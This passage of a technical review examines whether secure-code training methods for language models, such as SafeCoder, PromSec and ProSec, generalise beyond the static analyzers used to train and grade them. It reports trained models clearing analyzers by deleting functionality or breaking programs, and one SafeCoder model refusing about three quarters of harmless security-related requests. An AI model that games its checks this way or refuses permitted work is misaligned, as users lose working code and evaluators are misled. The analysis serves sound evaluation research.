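The first six types are fairly close to SafeCoder's training data because in each, the program uses untrusted input somewhere dangerous, as it does in SQL or command injection. XPath injection is practically SQL injection for XML documents, though both models already avoided it. CodeLlama-7B's average over the six fell from 54.3 to 43.0, and Mistral-7B's barely moved, from 46.6 to 47.8. A model that had learned to handle untrusted input carefully should have improved on this group. Both models did much worse on server-side request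 forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chooses. The last four types concern secrets and internal information and have less in common with the training data.

Mistral-7B's gain of 9.7 points in the original test is too large to come from random variation in the programs the model wrote, since with 100 programs per task that error is about 2 points at most. But the gain could easily come from the choice of tasks. On the 24 types in Li and colleagues' benchmark that SafeCoder never trained on, Mistral-7B's changes range from −90 to +40 points, with a standard deviation of about 28. An average of 15 changes that vary this much has a standard error of about 7 points.

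The gain also mostly disappears on the larger benchmark. Mistral-7B improved by about 3 points on the original ten types but lost about 9 on the other 14, so its average over all 24 untrained types fell from 55.9 to 52.0. CodeLlama-7B's average fell from 50.2 to 49.5. On the 20 trained types in the same benchmark, the two models gained 17 and 25 points. The different baseline leaves some doubt, but Mistral-7B's gain on the smaller benchmark was probably noise.

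### New languages but not new weaknesses

A second test on held-out types comes from a SafeCoder ablation that removed the 465 new samples and trained only on SVEN's pairs. StarCoder-1B's security score fell from 92.1 to 74.1, and Phi-2's fell from 90.9 to 69.2, slightly below its score with no security training.

The published scores for individual tasks show where StarCoder-1B lost ground. The table averages them for two groups of tasks.

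| Tasks | No security training | SVEN's data only | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN's weakness types in other languages (12 tasks) | 33.1 | 62.7 | 92.0 |
| Types that only the new data covers (30 tasks) | 67.2 | 68.3 | 87.2 |

Training on SVEN's data, which contains only Python and C/C++, nearly doubled the model's score on the same weaknesses in JavaScript, Ruby, Java and Go, but barely changed its score on other weaknesses. The model already scored above 95 on 17 of the 30 tasks that test those other weaknesses, leaving little room for improvement. On the remaining 13, it averaged 25.2 without security training, 27.7 with SVEN's data and 78.3 with all the data. SVEN's data did improve a few tasks, including one on buffer overflows (CWE-119), which rose from 57.1 to 78.7, and the data includes the closely related out-of-bounds reads and writes.

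People chose SVEN's pairs by hand, so this failure to transfer can't come from CodeQL's rules. A few hundred pairs with masked losses may teach a model only specific fixes, whoever selects them. That could also explain SafeCoder's result, so poor transfer across weakness types doesn't prove that a model has learned its analyzer's rules.

### SVEN's more encouraging results

He and Vechev had tested SVEN on unseen types themselves, and their results were better. On 12 tasks covering four CWEs, CodeGen-2.7B's score rose from 53.4 to 77.1. On 17 tasks covering 13 more CWEs, it rose from 49.1 to 57.3.

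Some of this improvement may have a shallow cause. The largest gains included tasks on unsafe deserialization (CWE-502), in which a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data. With the secure prefix, the model was more likely to choose the second of these lines:

```python
data = yaml.load(payload)
data = yaml.safe_load(payload)
```

The training data never used `safe_load`, but it did contain other functions whose names start with `safe_`, and He and Vechev thought this was the likely reason for the gain. A preference for such names carries over to new weaknesses and produces secure code here, but it would not help where the secure function has an ordinary name.

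SafeCoder's test was also harder than SVEN's. Its training data included seven of the 17 CWEs that were absent from SVEN's training, among them buffer overflow and deserialization, where SVEN had made some of its largest gains. The remaining ten became SafeCoder's held-out set.

*Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2026) retrained SafeCoder on six newer models and tested it on 12 tasks with CWEs unseen by the team's own method. Nine of those tasks, as the team points out, involve CWEs in SafeCoder's training data. SafeCoder raised StarCoder2-7B's correct-and-secure rate across all 12 tasks from 46.7% to 78.3%, but with this overlap the gain is not evidence of transfer.

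Their own method, which trains on SVEN's pairs, raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's correct-and-secure rate on the same tasks by 39.1 points, mostly because the model wrote more working programs. The secure share of correct programs rose by only about 6 points.

Another recent method, SafeEdit, edits a model's weights directly and had small gains on unseen weakness types. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that it raised the average security score by 5.5 points for one Llama model and 0.7 for another.

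### The limits of grading with CodeQL

CodeQL selected SafeCoder's new training samples and graded every program in the security tests. In addition, He and colleagues adapted 42 of the 60 tasks from examples in CodeQL's repository. Both hypotheses predict a large gain under these conditions, so the 25-point gain on trained types can't distinguish general habits from learned rules.

Testing on held-out types also cannot show whether the gain would carry over to another analyzer. A model might learn to prevent SQL injection, including variants that CodeQL misses, without getting better at preventing request forgery. Other researchers have since rescanned code from SafeCoder's models with Bearer and Bandit and tested its data under a second detector.

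CodeQL may at least be reliable on tasks like these when it reports no vulnerability. Li and colleagues manually checked 291 programs that it had passed in their benchmark and found all of them secure. It missed about two thirds of the vulnerable programs in Firouzi and Ghafari's GPT-4o set, but those tasks were not built around CodeQL's rules.

A secure program may still not do its job. SafeCoder only slightly reduced the models' functional correctness when He and colleagues measured it on separate, general coding benchmarks. Peng and colleagues tested function and security on the same programs with CWEval, their benchmark of exploit tests. CodeLlama-7B trained with SafeCoder wrote fewer working programs than the original model, and fewer that were both correct and secure. Peng and colleagues suggested that the trained model may have learned to avoid security-sensitive code altogether.

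Li and colleagues found the same decline on CWEval, where the correct-and-secure rate fell from 8.9% to 7.1% for CodeLlama-7B and from 12.5% to 11.5% for Mistral-7B. These rates are low, but such models can improve on the benchmark, since CodeLlama-7B reached 22.9% after training on Li and colleagues' own dataset.

By contrast, when Wang and colleagues combined functional tests with CodeQL, SafeCoder raised the correct-and-secure rate on the weakness types in its training data for all six of their models, by 11 points on average. The results may disagree partly because some of CWEval's 31 CWEs are outside that training data. They may also disagree because CodeQL was used to select the training data and CWEval's exploit tests were not.

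## Hardened models rescanned with other analyzers

CodeQL helped select SafeCoder's training data and also graded its programs, so an obvious next step is to scan such programs with analyzers that had no part in the training. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2026) scanned programs from SafeCoder and three other methods with CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit, and ran functional tests on the same programs. In the most direct comparison, Bearer flagged a quarter fewer programs after a method optimized the code against Bandit. But the method also solved over a third fewer tasks, so some of the alerts probably disappeared because the code no longer did what the task required.

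Earlier results for the four methods are hard to compare. *Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) argues that studies in this field use such different datasets and analyzers that their reported gains can't be compared.

### Four methods and their links to an analyzer

| Method | How it tries to make code safer | Role of an analyzer |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN | Trained prefix in front of the prompt | None in training, since people picked the data |
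| SafeCoder | Fine-tuning on secure and vulnerable code | CodeQL verified over a third of the security data |
| CodeGuard+ | Constraints on the code as the model writes it | Analyzers' findings determined the constraints in this study |
| PromSec | Repeatedly rewritten prompts | Bandit counts the weaknesses in each round |

The held-out analyzers are Bearer and Bandit for SafeCoder, and CodeQL and Bearer for PromSec. SVEN has no training analyzer, so rescanning its code can show whether it became safer, but not whether secure coding learned from one analyzer transfers to another.

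CodeGuard+ changes the decoding algorithm, which picks each token using the probabilities the model assigns, and doesn't train the model. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes this method, which requires the finished program to satisfy certain constraints. (The paper uses the name CodeGuard+ for its benchmark, but Dai and colleagues use it for the decoding method.) Each constraint is a keyword or a short template. One might require `snprintf`, a C function that limits how much text a program writes into a buffer, and another might require a bounds check with the array's name filled in. With constraints written by hand for each task, the small model CodeGen-2.7B reached a correct-and-secure rate of 51.3%, compared with 36.3% for the same model with SVEN.

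Dai and colleagues had too many tasks to choose CodeGuard+'s constraints by hand, so they based them on the CWEs that the analyzers had reported in the original model's code. They acknowledge that this told CodeGuard+ in advance what to avoid. It also means that their study has no truly held-out analyzer for CodeGuard+.

PromSec, by Nazzal and Khreishah (2024), in *PromSec*, leaves the model alone and changes the prompt. It works in a loop:

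1. The language model writes a program from the user's prompt.
2. Bandit counts the weaknesses in the program. If there are none, PromSec stops.
3. Otherwise, PromSec converts the program into a graph, usually of its possible execution paths, and a small neural network edits the graph to remove weaknesses.
4. PromSec turns the edited graph back into code and asks the language model for a prompt that could have produced that code.
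5. The language model writes a new program from the new prompt, and the loop starts again, for up to 20 rounds in the original experiments.

The aim is to find the prompt that minimizes

α · k(c) + β · d(c, c₀)

where c is the program that the prompt produces, c₀ is the original program, k(c) is the number of weaknesses Bandit reports and d(c, c₀) is how much the program's function has changed. Nazzal and Khreishah set both weights to 1. They estimated d mainly from the similarity of the two programs' graphs, because running proper tests on every program would have taken too much manual work.

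The loss that trains the graph network also includes Bandit's counts. Because the language model's weights never change, PromSec can only show whether code optimized against one analyzer also rates as safer under another, not whether a model has learned to write secure code.

### Compared with the untrained model

Dai and colleagues tested five small open models. They also tested GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, but only with PromSec. All seven models are now outdated. The tasks came from two mostly Python benchmarks. BigCodeBench has 1,140 general programming tasks with unit tests. SecCodePLT has 1,201 security tasks but lacked the functional tests the team needed, so they had a language model write test inputs and ran the benchmark's reference solutions to get the correct outputs. They call the result SecCodePLT+.

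After SafeCoder training, 98.8% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's programs on BigCodeBench were clean according to CodeQL, 65.4% according to Bearer and 74.8% according to Bandit. Before any security training, the rates were almost the same, at nearly 100%, around 65% and around 75%. The 33-point gap between CodeQL and Bearer therefore reflects a difference between the analyzers and is not evidence that the model learned little beyond CodeQL's rules.

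CodeQL can't show much improvement on these tasks because it flags so few programs. It flagged 11 of GPT-4o's 1,140 programs, so even a perfect hardening method could lower the flagged share by only about one percentage point. CodeQL may flag so few because BigCodeBench asks for standalone functions, which receive their input as arguments and often contain nothing that CodeQL recognizes as a source of untrusted input. In one case, Qwen2.5-Coder with CodeGuard+ wrote a function that runs whatever shell script the caller supplies. CodeQL reported nothing, even with its extended rules for command injection.

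Whether such a function is vulnerable depends on the program around it. It is harmless if a developer always passes it the same trusted script, but it is a serious flaw if an attacker can choose the script. Bearer and Bandit may therefore count many risks that matter only in some settings. Bearer's most frequent finding in SafeCoder's Qwen2.5-Coder programs was a weak or risky cryptographic algorithm (CWE-327), which it reported 200 times.

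The rescans give no sign that SafeCoder's training transfers to other analyzers. Bearer's and Bandit's scores for Qwen2.5-Coder barely changed, and Bandit rated Mistral-7B's code less secure after training. However, this is a weak test of transfer, because CodeQL, the analyzer used in training, didn't report a noticeable gain on these programs either.

### PromSec with Bearer as the held-out analyzer

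PromSec gives a better test because its training analyzer, Bandit, flags about a quarter of the original programs on BigCodeBench, so an improvement would be visible. The table shows results for the two OpenAI models, with the original model to the left of each arrow and PromSec to the right. In the last column, a program counts as secure if none of the three analyzers flags it.

| Model and benchmark | Clean by Bandit | Clean by Bearer | Tasks solved | Correct-and-secure rate |
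|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, BigCodeBench | 75.4 → 84.7 | 64.5 → 73.3 | 50.8 → 31.7 | 32.2 → 24.5 |
| GPT-4o, BigCodeBench | 74.8 → 74.5 | 64.0 → 68.6 | 60.4 → 46.2 | 37.7 → 35.6 |
| GPT-3.5, SecCodePLT+ | 81.3 → 80.4 | 73.2 → 72.4 | 5.7 → 6.0 | 3.1 → 3.2 |
| GPT-4o, SecCodePLT+ | 80.4 → 84.0 | 75.1 → 77.8 | 8.7 → 7.3 | 4.0 → 3.5 |

GPT-3.5's results on BigCodeBench come closest to what we would expect if the model had learned general secure coding habits. The number of programs that Bandit flags fell 38%, from 280 to 175, and the number that Bearer flags fell 25%, from 405 to 305.

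But overlap between the two analyzers could explain the whole fall in Bearer's count. Bearer flagged 100 fewer programs and Bandit 105 fewer, and these could be mostly the same programs. Dai and colleagues don't report how many programs only Bearer flagged, so we can't rule this out. PromSec also solved 218 fewer tasks, and a broken program may trigger fewer alerts without being any better written.

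For GPT-4o on BigCodeBench, Bearer's clean rate rose by almost 5 points while Bandit's fell slightly, even though PromSec is meant to satisfy Bandit. Bearer's gain therefore can't have come from a net improvement on Bandit's findings. Perhaps the rewritten prompts changed the code in ways that only Bearer's rules detect.

The analyzers' results also conflict for the open models. On SecCodePLT+, PromSec raised Bandit's clean rate for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and Mistral-7B but lowered Bearer's. We would expect this if PromSec had only removed the patterns Bandit detects and sometimes replaced them with others that Bearer flags. Bearer's clean rate also fell by nearly 9% for CodeLlama-7B. On BigCodeBench, by contrast, PromSec improved the security scores of all four open models tested.

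Some of the smaller differences may be noise. A full run took about 18 days on one graphics processor, so the team repeated the experiments only for Qwen2.5-Coder. Its three runs gave consistent results.

### PromSec's test on masked weakness types

Nazzal and Khreishah tested whether PromSec works on weaknesses missing from its training. They removed every example of one or two weaknesses from the graph network's training data, then ran PromSec on programs with those weaknesses. They did this for OS command injection (CWE-78), for command injection and SQL injection (CWE-89) together, and for hard-coded passwords (CWE-259). In each case, PromSec became only slightly worse at fixing the weaknesses left out of training. They concluded that it can transfer to new types of weakness.

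Masking the first two together was a sensible precaution, because both come from mishandled user input and practice on one could help with the other. But the masking applied only to the graph network's training. When PromSec ran on the test programs, Bandit still counted the masked weakness, and the loop continued as long as Bandit found any. PromSec therefore had up to 20 attempts to satisfy a rule that was supposed to be new to it, and Bandit also graded the results.

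The test suggests that the graph network's edits work on more than the weaknesses it trained on. In a separate experiment without that network, PromSec removed far fewer weaknesses, so repeated attempts by the language model alone don't explain its success. But because only Bandit scanned the programs, we can't tell whether they became safer or just stopped matching Bandit's rules.

One of the repairs in the paper shows the difference. The original program asks the user for a command and runs it with the first line below. The second line comes from what Nazzal and Khreishah present as the secured version:

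```python
return subprocess.getoutput(command)
return subprocess.check_output(shlex.split(command), stderr=subprocess.STDOUT, text=True)
```

The first line passes the text to a shell, where a semicolon can start a second command. The second line runs a single program without a shell, which prevents this. That is enough when the command is fixed and the user supplies only part of it, such as a file name. But here the user types the whole command, so entering `cat /etc/passwd` returns the contents of that file in either version.

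### A manual check of 42 programs

Dai and colleagues also checked the analyzers' verdicts by hand on a random sample of programs that Mistral-7B with SVEN wrote for SecCodePLT+. They report a sample of 44, but each tool's results add up to 42 programs, half of them vulnerable.

| | Vulnerable programs flagged, of 21 | Secure programs flagged, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
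| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B as a judge | 20 | 18 |
| Llama 3.3-70B as a judge | 21 | 21 |

CodeQL's recall was about 10%, compared with 34% in the larger human-labelled study of GPT-4o's code. With only 21 vulnerable programs in the sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 29%. Together, the analyzers caught at most 14 of the 21, and fewer if any two caught the same program. The study's combined scores would therefore count at least a third of the vulnerable programs as secure.

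The language-model judges don't solve this problem. Llama 3.3 flagged all 42 programs as vulnerable, and Qwen2.5-72B flagged 38. They found nearly all the flaws only because they flagged nearly every program, so Dai and colleagues left them out of the combined scores.

The sample covers one method, one model and one benchmark, and the team checked only hardened code. Without a matching sample from the untrained model, it can't show whether SVEN reduced the number of flaws that the analyzers miss.

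### Deleted code that looks like transfer

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) points out that code that does nothing has no weaknesses. Dai and colleagues found an example on BigCodeBench, in a task to create a number of text files in a given directory and write a random digit into each one. DeepSeek-Coder's original program worked, but they judged it vulnerable because it used the directory name without checking it. With CodeGuard+, the model dropped the code that creates and writes the files, leaving a useless program in which an analyzer would have nothing to flag.

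To find out how common this is, they looked at DeepSeek-Coder programs on BigCodeBench that had originally worked but triggered an alert. The published percentages imply that there were 146 of these. The team inspected the ones that each method had made clean but broken:

| | SVEN | SafeCoder | CodeGuard+ | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs inspected | 69 | 20 | 31 | 63 |
| Vulnerable code simply removed | 52 (75%) | 12 (60%) | 21 (68%) | 58 (92%) |
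| Nonsense output | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Code unrelated to the task | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Still vulnerable, but analyzers missed it | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

These percentages apply only to programs that became clean and stopped working, so they don't mean that 60% of SafeCoder's improvements are deletions. Five of SafeCoder's 20 cases were still vulnerable on inspection.

Of the 222 DeepSeek-Coder programs that had worked without triggering an alert, 63 no longer worked after SafeCoder training, though they still triggered no alert. A model that had learned only to delete flagged lines would not have changed these programs, so the training probably also made the model worse at programming in general.

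Deleting code can look like transfer because deleted code can't trigger any analyzer's rules. In the worked example, analyzers A and B each flag 200 of the 1,000 original programs, and 50 of the programs B flags are not flagged by A. Suppose a model learns nothing about security but leaves a random fifth of its programs empty. Both counts then fall to 160, and the number that only B flags falls from 50 to 40, which would wrongly look like evidence that the model had learned general secure coding habits. Exploit tests and human reviewers would also find fewer flaws because there would be less code to examine.

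PromSec's design makes it easy to succeed by deleting code, because removing a line clears any alert on it and the penalty for changing what the program does depends on a rough measure of similarity. When Nazzal and Khreishah ran the graph network without the language model, it removed about as many weaknesses as the full system, but its programs were much less similar to the originals.

Lunghi and colleagues retested PromSec with a graph network they trained themselves, because the released code didn't include a trained one. On RiskyPy, the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's programs that Bandit flagged fell from 74.0% to 38.4%, and the share flagged by Semgrep, which PromSec doesn't use, fell from 74.0% to 39.7%. Judged by the two analyzers alone, transfer would be almost perfect, but the number of working programs fell from 53 of 73 to one. The team's language-model judge was also misled, rating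 68.5% of the programs secure, up from 47.9%.

With the much stronger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, fewer programs broke, but PromSec left both analyzers' flag rates on RiskyPy unchanged at 90.0%.

### Counting only programs that work

Functional tests solve most of this problem if they run on the same programs as the security tests. Nazzal and Khreishah tested function on only 20 specially prepared programs, running each 1,000 times on random inputs, and PromSec preserved the output of all 20. On BigCodeBench, which has tests for every task, PromSec broke many of GPT-3.5's programs.

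The correct-and-secure rate is harder to inflate, since an empty program counts as a failure. Fu and colleagues used it to re-examine SVEN on CodeGen-2.7B. SVEN raised security by 18.3 points, to 71.9%, on the measure He and Vechev had used, which ignores whether the code works. It raised the correct-and-secure rate by only 3.1 points, to 29.1%.

Dai and colleagues found no general improvement in the correct-and-secure rate. On BigCodeBench, SafeCoder significantly lowered the rate for four of the five open models and made no significant difference for Qwen2.5-Coder (p = 0.74). PromSec more than halved the rate for Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. Only CodeGuard+, which was given in advance the weaknesses to avoid, significantly raised it, for CodeLlama-7B and Mistral-7B.

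The team considered this measure too strict, because a developer can still use a program that fails one test out of ten. They proposed a graded alternative called SAFE. Dai, Xu and Tao (2026), in *Poster*, a short summary of the same study, give a formula that for a single program becomes

SAFE = s · (e^q − 1) ÷ (e − 1)

Here s is 1 if no analyzer flags the program and 0 otherwise, and q is the share of unit tests it passes. An unflagged program that passes half its tests scores (1.649 − 1) ÷ (2.718 − 1), or about 0.38. A program scores 0 if any analyzer flags it or if it passes no tests.

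The partial credit still slightly rewards deleting functionality. A program stripped of most of its functionality scores 0.13 if it still returns the right kind of value and passes one test in five, whereas a working program with an alert scores zero. With PromSec, GPT-4o's average SAFE score on BigCodeBench barely changed, from 0.479 to 0.477, even though the share of tasks it solved fell by 14 percentage points.

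The secure share of correct programs can also mislead, because it can rise even when no program is repaired. With PromSec, GPT-3.5's share on BigCodeBench rose from 63% to 77%, but the number of tasks it solved fell from 579 to 361, and the number it solved without an alert fell from 367 to 279. PromSec would have produced the same figures if it had broken 130 of the flagged programs and 88 of the clean ones without repairing any.

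Comparing each task's original program with PromSec's version gives a better idea of how much PromSec repaired. The published percentages imply that 115 of the 367 working, clean originals stopped working and another six began to trigger alerts. At most 246 stayed working and clean, so at least 33 of PromSec's 279 working, clean programs must come from tasks where the original was flagged or failed its tests. Some of these are probably real security repairs, but Dai and colleagues don't report how many flagged programs became clean and still worked.

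## ProSec and the transfer of CodeQL-checked data to a second analyzer

Rescans of SafeCoder's programs could show little, because CodeQL flagged almost none of them even before training. *ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) provides a better comparison because its method trains models with a different analyzer. The researchers trained the same models on ProSec's and SafeCoder's data, then graded them all with ProSec's analyzer to show that their own data was better. They did not present this as a test of transfer, but SafeCoder's data was built without that analyzer. In the paper's later version, SafeCoder's data produced between a third and two thirds of the improvement that ProSec's did, but overlap between the two analyzers' rules could account for all of SafeCoder's improvement.

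### How ProSec builds its training pairs

ProSec provokes a model into writing vulnerable code and then has the model repair it. It starts with ordinary programming requests from a public dataset and works through combinations of a language and a CWE:

1. ProSec rewrites an ordinary request around a scenario in which the weakness is likely to occur.
2. It groups similar requests and keeps one from each group, so that the data stays varied.
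3. The model being trained answers both the rewritten request and the ordinary one.
4. The analyzer scans the answer to the rewritten request. If it finds nothing, ProSec drops the case.
5. Otherwise, the model sees its own program and the alert, and writes a repair.
6. The analyzer scans the repair, and ProSec keeps it only if there are no alerts.

Each surviving case gives a pair in which the repair y⁺ is preferred to the vulnerable program y⁻. ProSec trains on these pairs with a preference loss called SimPO:

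L = −Σ log σ( (λ/|y⁺|) · log p(y⁺|x) − (λ/|y⁻|) · log p(y⁻|x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a program, and λ is a scaling factor. SimPO compares the average log-probability per token of the two programs, so a repair isn't penalized for being longer. Unlike DPO, it doesn't compare the model with an earlier copy of the model. The margin γ pushes the model to give the repair a clearly higher average than the other program.

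An answer that passes the analyzer may teach the model nothing, although such answers are easier to use than repairs. For example, a model asked for a program that lists the files in a directory might paste the user's input into a shell command, which allows command injection. It might also run a fixed example command, which triggers no alert because it ignores the user's input. In a test on Phi-3-mini, training on repairs cut the average rate of flagged programs from 40.8% to 27.8%, while training on answers that were clean from the start cut it only to 33.7%.

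A repair can also break the program. For the directory example, Xu, Su and colleagues recommend passing the arguments to Python's `os.system` as a list. That function accepts only a single string, so the program would crash. ProSec never runs the repairs, so one like this could become the preferred answer.

If the repairs introduce a function such as `sanitize` that appears only in preferred programs, the model may start calling it everywhere, even in programs that just print text. ProSec therefore adds pairs for the ordinary requests, with the model's ordinary answer preferred and the security repair rejected. Without these pairs, the trained model did much worse on general coding tests, but it would have scored better with the analyzer because it rarely triggered a warning.

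As first described, ProSec doesn't scan the ordinary answers for vulnerabilities. If an ordinary answer is vulnerable, its preference pair trains the model to prefer that answer to a program that passed the analyzer.

### The detector behind the training and the test

The ProSec paper doesn't name its analyzer, but it cites *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the Insecure Code Detector. ProSec's test uses the same team's benchmark and follows their setup, so the detector was almost certainly both the training analyzer and the grader.

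The detector has about 189 rules for 50 CWEs in eight languages. Some are regular expressions, and the others use Semgrep or Weggli, a pattern-matching tool for C and C++. Bhatt and colleagues also used the detector to create the test. They searched open-source code for lines it flagged, then had a language model turn the surrounding code into programming requests. The detector therefore influenced ProSec's training data, the choice of test tasks and the grades.

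Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 AI-written programs per language by hand and found that the detector had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%. The recall figure is probably too high, since the programs were written in response to prompts based on code that the detector could already flag. Liu and colleagues replaced the detector with CodeGuru when they used the benchmark, because they considered pattern matching too inaccurate.

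The detector looks for risky coding practices, which are not always vulnerabilities. One sample rule in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) is a regular expression that matches calls to `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits. Wu and colleagues show how an untrained model used the function to add a slash to a string. In shortened form:

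```c
char *result = malloc(strlen(str) + 2);
strcpy(result, str);
strcat(result, "/");
```

The buffer has exactly enough room for the string, the slash and the terminating zero. The copy can overflow only if something lengthens the string after the program has measured it, which is the risk Wu and colleagues point to. A model can satisfy the rule by never calling `strcpy`, but doing so would improve security only slightly in a program like this one.

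### SafeCoder's data under the detector

Xu, Su and colleagues chose 38 combinations of language and CWE that SafeCoder's data also covers, and tested them with 694 requests. The results therefore can't show transfer to new weakness types. The table gives the percentage of programs that the detector flagged, averaged over five languages. ProSec's figures differ between the paper's first version and its later one.

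| Model | Before | ProSec's data, first version | ProSec's data, later version | SafeCoder's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 50.6 | 28.9 | 33.5 | 44.7 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 52.0 | 28.6 | 26.0 | 40.3 |

In the later version, SafeCoder's data lowered Phi-3-mini's rate by 5.9 points and ProSec's data lowered it by 17.1, so SafeCoder's data achieved about 34% of ProSec's reduction. For CodeLlama-7B, the share was 45%. In the first version, the corresponding shares were 27% and 50%.

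ProSec's dataset is much larger, which accounts for some of the difference. With equal amounts of data, the flagged rate fell from 40.8% to 33.1% with SafeCoder's data and to 28.9% with a subset of ProSec's. SafeCoder's reduction was therefore about 65% of ProSec's, a larger share than with the full ProSec dataset.

The average also hides large differences between languages. This table uses the first version's results and shows how many points each dataset took off the flagged rate:

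| Model and data | C | C++ | Java | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, ProSec | 61.0 | 27.1 | 8.9 | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| Phi-3-mini, SafeCoder | 5.7 | 7.3 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| CodeLlama-7B, ProSec | 35.4 | 24.1 | 21.6 | 21.0 | 15.3 |
| CodeLlama-7B, SafeCoder | 10.3 | 14.6 | 8.7 | 9.8 | 15.1 |

About 80% of ProSec's gain on Phi-3-mini came from C and C++. This may be partly because a model can satisfy rules like the one for `strcpy` by avoiding a few function names. In Python, training on SafeCoder's data worked better than training on ProSec's for Phi-3-mini and about as well for CodeLlama-7B, even though only ProSec had used the detector to build its data.

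### Other explanations for the gain

This suggests partial transfer from one analyzer to another within known weakness types, but the two datasets differed in more than the analyzer. ProSec's pairs consist of programs the model wrote itself, in answer to requests much like those in the test, while SafeCoder's come from other people's GitHub commits. Xu, Su and colleagues note that preference training tends to work better on a model's own outputs, so SafeCoder's data had a disadvantage unrelated to CodeQL. This would mean the shares understate the transfer.

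ProSec's results would overstate transfer between analyzers if the detector's rules overlap with CodeQL's. Training on SafeCoder's data reduced the average share of code that the detector flagged by 12% for Phi-3-mini and 23% for CodeLlama-7B, relative to each model's starting rate. Overlap alone could explain the larger fall if CodeQL's rules covered 23% of the detector's alerts and training removed all of those. If training removed only three quarters of them, as it did with CodeQL's alerts in SafeCoder's own tests, the overlap would have to be about 31%. Overlaps between analyzers can be larger than that, since CodeQL caught 56% of Semgrep's real findings in GPT-4o's programs. ProSec doesn't report which alerts disappeared, so its results don't show that the models learned more than CodeQL's rules.

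SafeCoder's hand-picked pairs, all in Python and C/C++, may also account for much of the gain in those languages. The gains in Java and JavaScript look like better evidence that the CodeQL-checked part helped, but the hand-picked pairs could have contributed there too, since they had improved StarCoder-1B's results in languages they didn't contain, even without the CodeQL-checked part.

Finally, some of the gain may come from programs that don't work. Xu, Su and colleagues tested whether generated code worked on separate coding benchmarks, where ProSec changed average scores by at most about two points. Those benchmarks don't measure whether the programs in the security test still worked.

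### Later tests of ProSec's models

Wu and colleagues tested security and function on the same tasks. The first two columns below use Bhatt and colleagues' benchmark, where a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored how well each program fulfilled the request. The last column gives the average share of CWEval's functional tests that programs passed when run, counting insecure programs as zero.

| Model | Not flagged by the detector | Function score | Secure function on CWEval |
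|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, original | 64.5 | 36.3 | 19.0 |
| with ProSec | 77.0 | 13.9 | 13.6 |
| with SafeCoder | 79.1 | 25.9 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, original | 62.4 | 45.6 | 30.4 |
| with ProSec | 71.7 | 22.7 | 11.8 |
| with SafeCoder | 70.2 | 35.6 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, original | 61.5 | 54.3 | 32.9 |
| with ProSec | 69.3 | 25.7 | 25.0 |
| with SafeCoder | 67.9 | 39.4 | 16.0 |

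Under the detector, SafeCoder's gain was at least 80% of ProSec's for every model, and for CodeLlama-7B it was larger than ProSec's. But ProSec at least halved the function score for every model, while SafeCoder cut it by between a fifth and a third. CodeLlama-7B scored 26.0% on HumanEval+, a general coding benchmark, both before and after ProSec, so a general benchmark evidently can fail to show a severe loss on security-related tasks.

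Wu and colleagues were promoting a competing method, and Gemini's functionality scores are less reliable than executed tests. They also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on ProSec data made for CodeLlama-7B, although ProSec is meant to train each model on its own mistakes. None of this explains why the other two models did worse on CWEval. *ASTRA* (2025) retested both methods on Bhatt and colleagues' benchmark, along with DPO training on a version of SafeCoder's data, and concluded that none of them reduced vulnerable code enough.

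Liu and colleagues' results are more favorable to ProSec. They applied both methods to Qwen2.5-14B and graded the programs with CodeGuru, which is held out for both methods, and CodeQL, which is held out only for ProSec.

| Test | Original | ProSec | SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure by CodeGuru, Bhatt and colleagues' tasks | 64.9 | 75.5 | 74.4 |
| Secure by CodeQL, CodeLMSec tasks | 39.6 | 52.1 | 97.9 |
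| CWEval, Python | 48.0 | 56.0 | 20.0 |
| HumanEval+ | 79.9 | 82.3 | 48.8 |
| Harmless security-related requests answered | 90.1 | 94.3 | 26.3 |

SafeCoder's 97.9% under the analyzer that checked part of its data is poor evidence of secure coding. The trained model refused or failed to answer about three quarters of the harmless requests, and a refusal contains no code to flag. SafeCoder's gain under CodeGuru is poor evidence for the same reason.

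ProSec's model improved under both held-out analyzers without refusing more often or losing general coding ability. This is better evidence of transfer than ProSec's own test, though overlapping rules could again explain the improvement. Its gain on CWEval would not depend on shared rules in the same way, but the scores are consistent with a set of 25 tasks, in which case an 8-point gain would be two programs.

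SafeCoder's collapse in that experiment doesn't seem to be inevitable. In *SoK*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied SafeCoder to a closely related 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and ran exploit tests. On CWEval, the share of programs that were both correct and secure barely changed, from 41.2% to 40.3%. On BaxBench's web back ends, it rose from 3.8% to 8.4%, or from about 15 of 392 programs to 33. More programs worked, but the share of working programs that were secure also rose, from 30.0% to 49.3%. These counts are small and come from one program per task, and the models with and without SafeCoder solved different sets of tasks. Still, overlap between analyzers can't explain a gain in exploit tests.

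## Reinforcement learning with a detector as the reward

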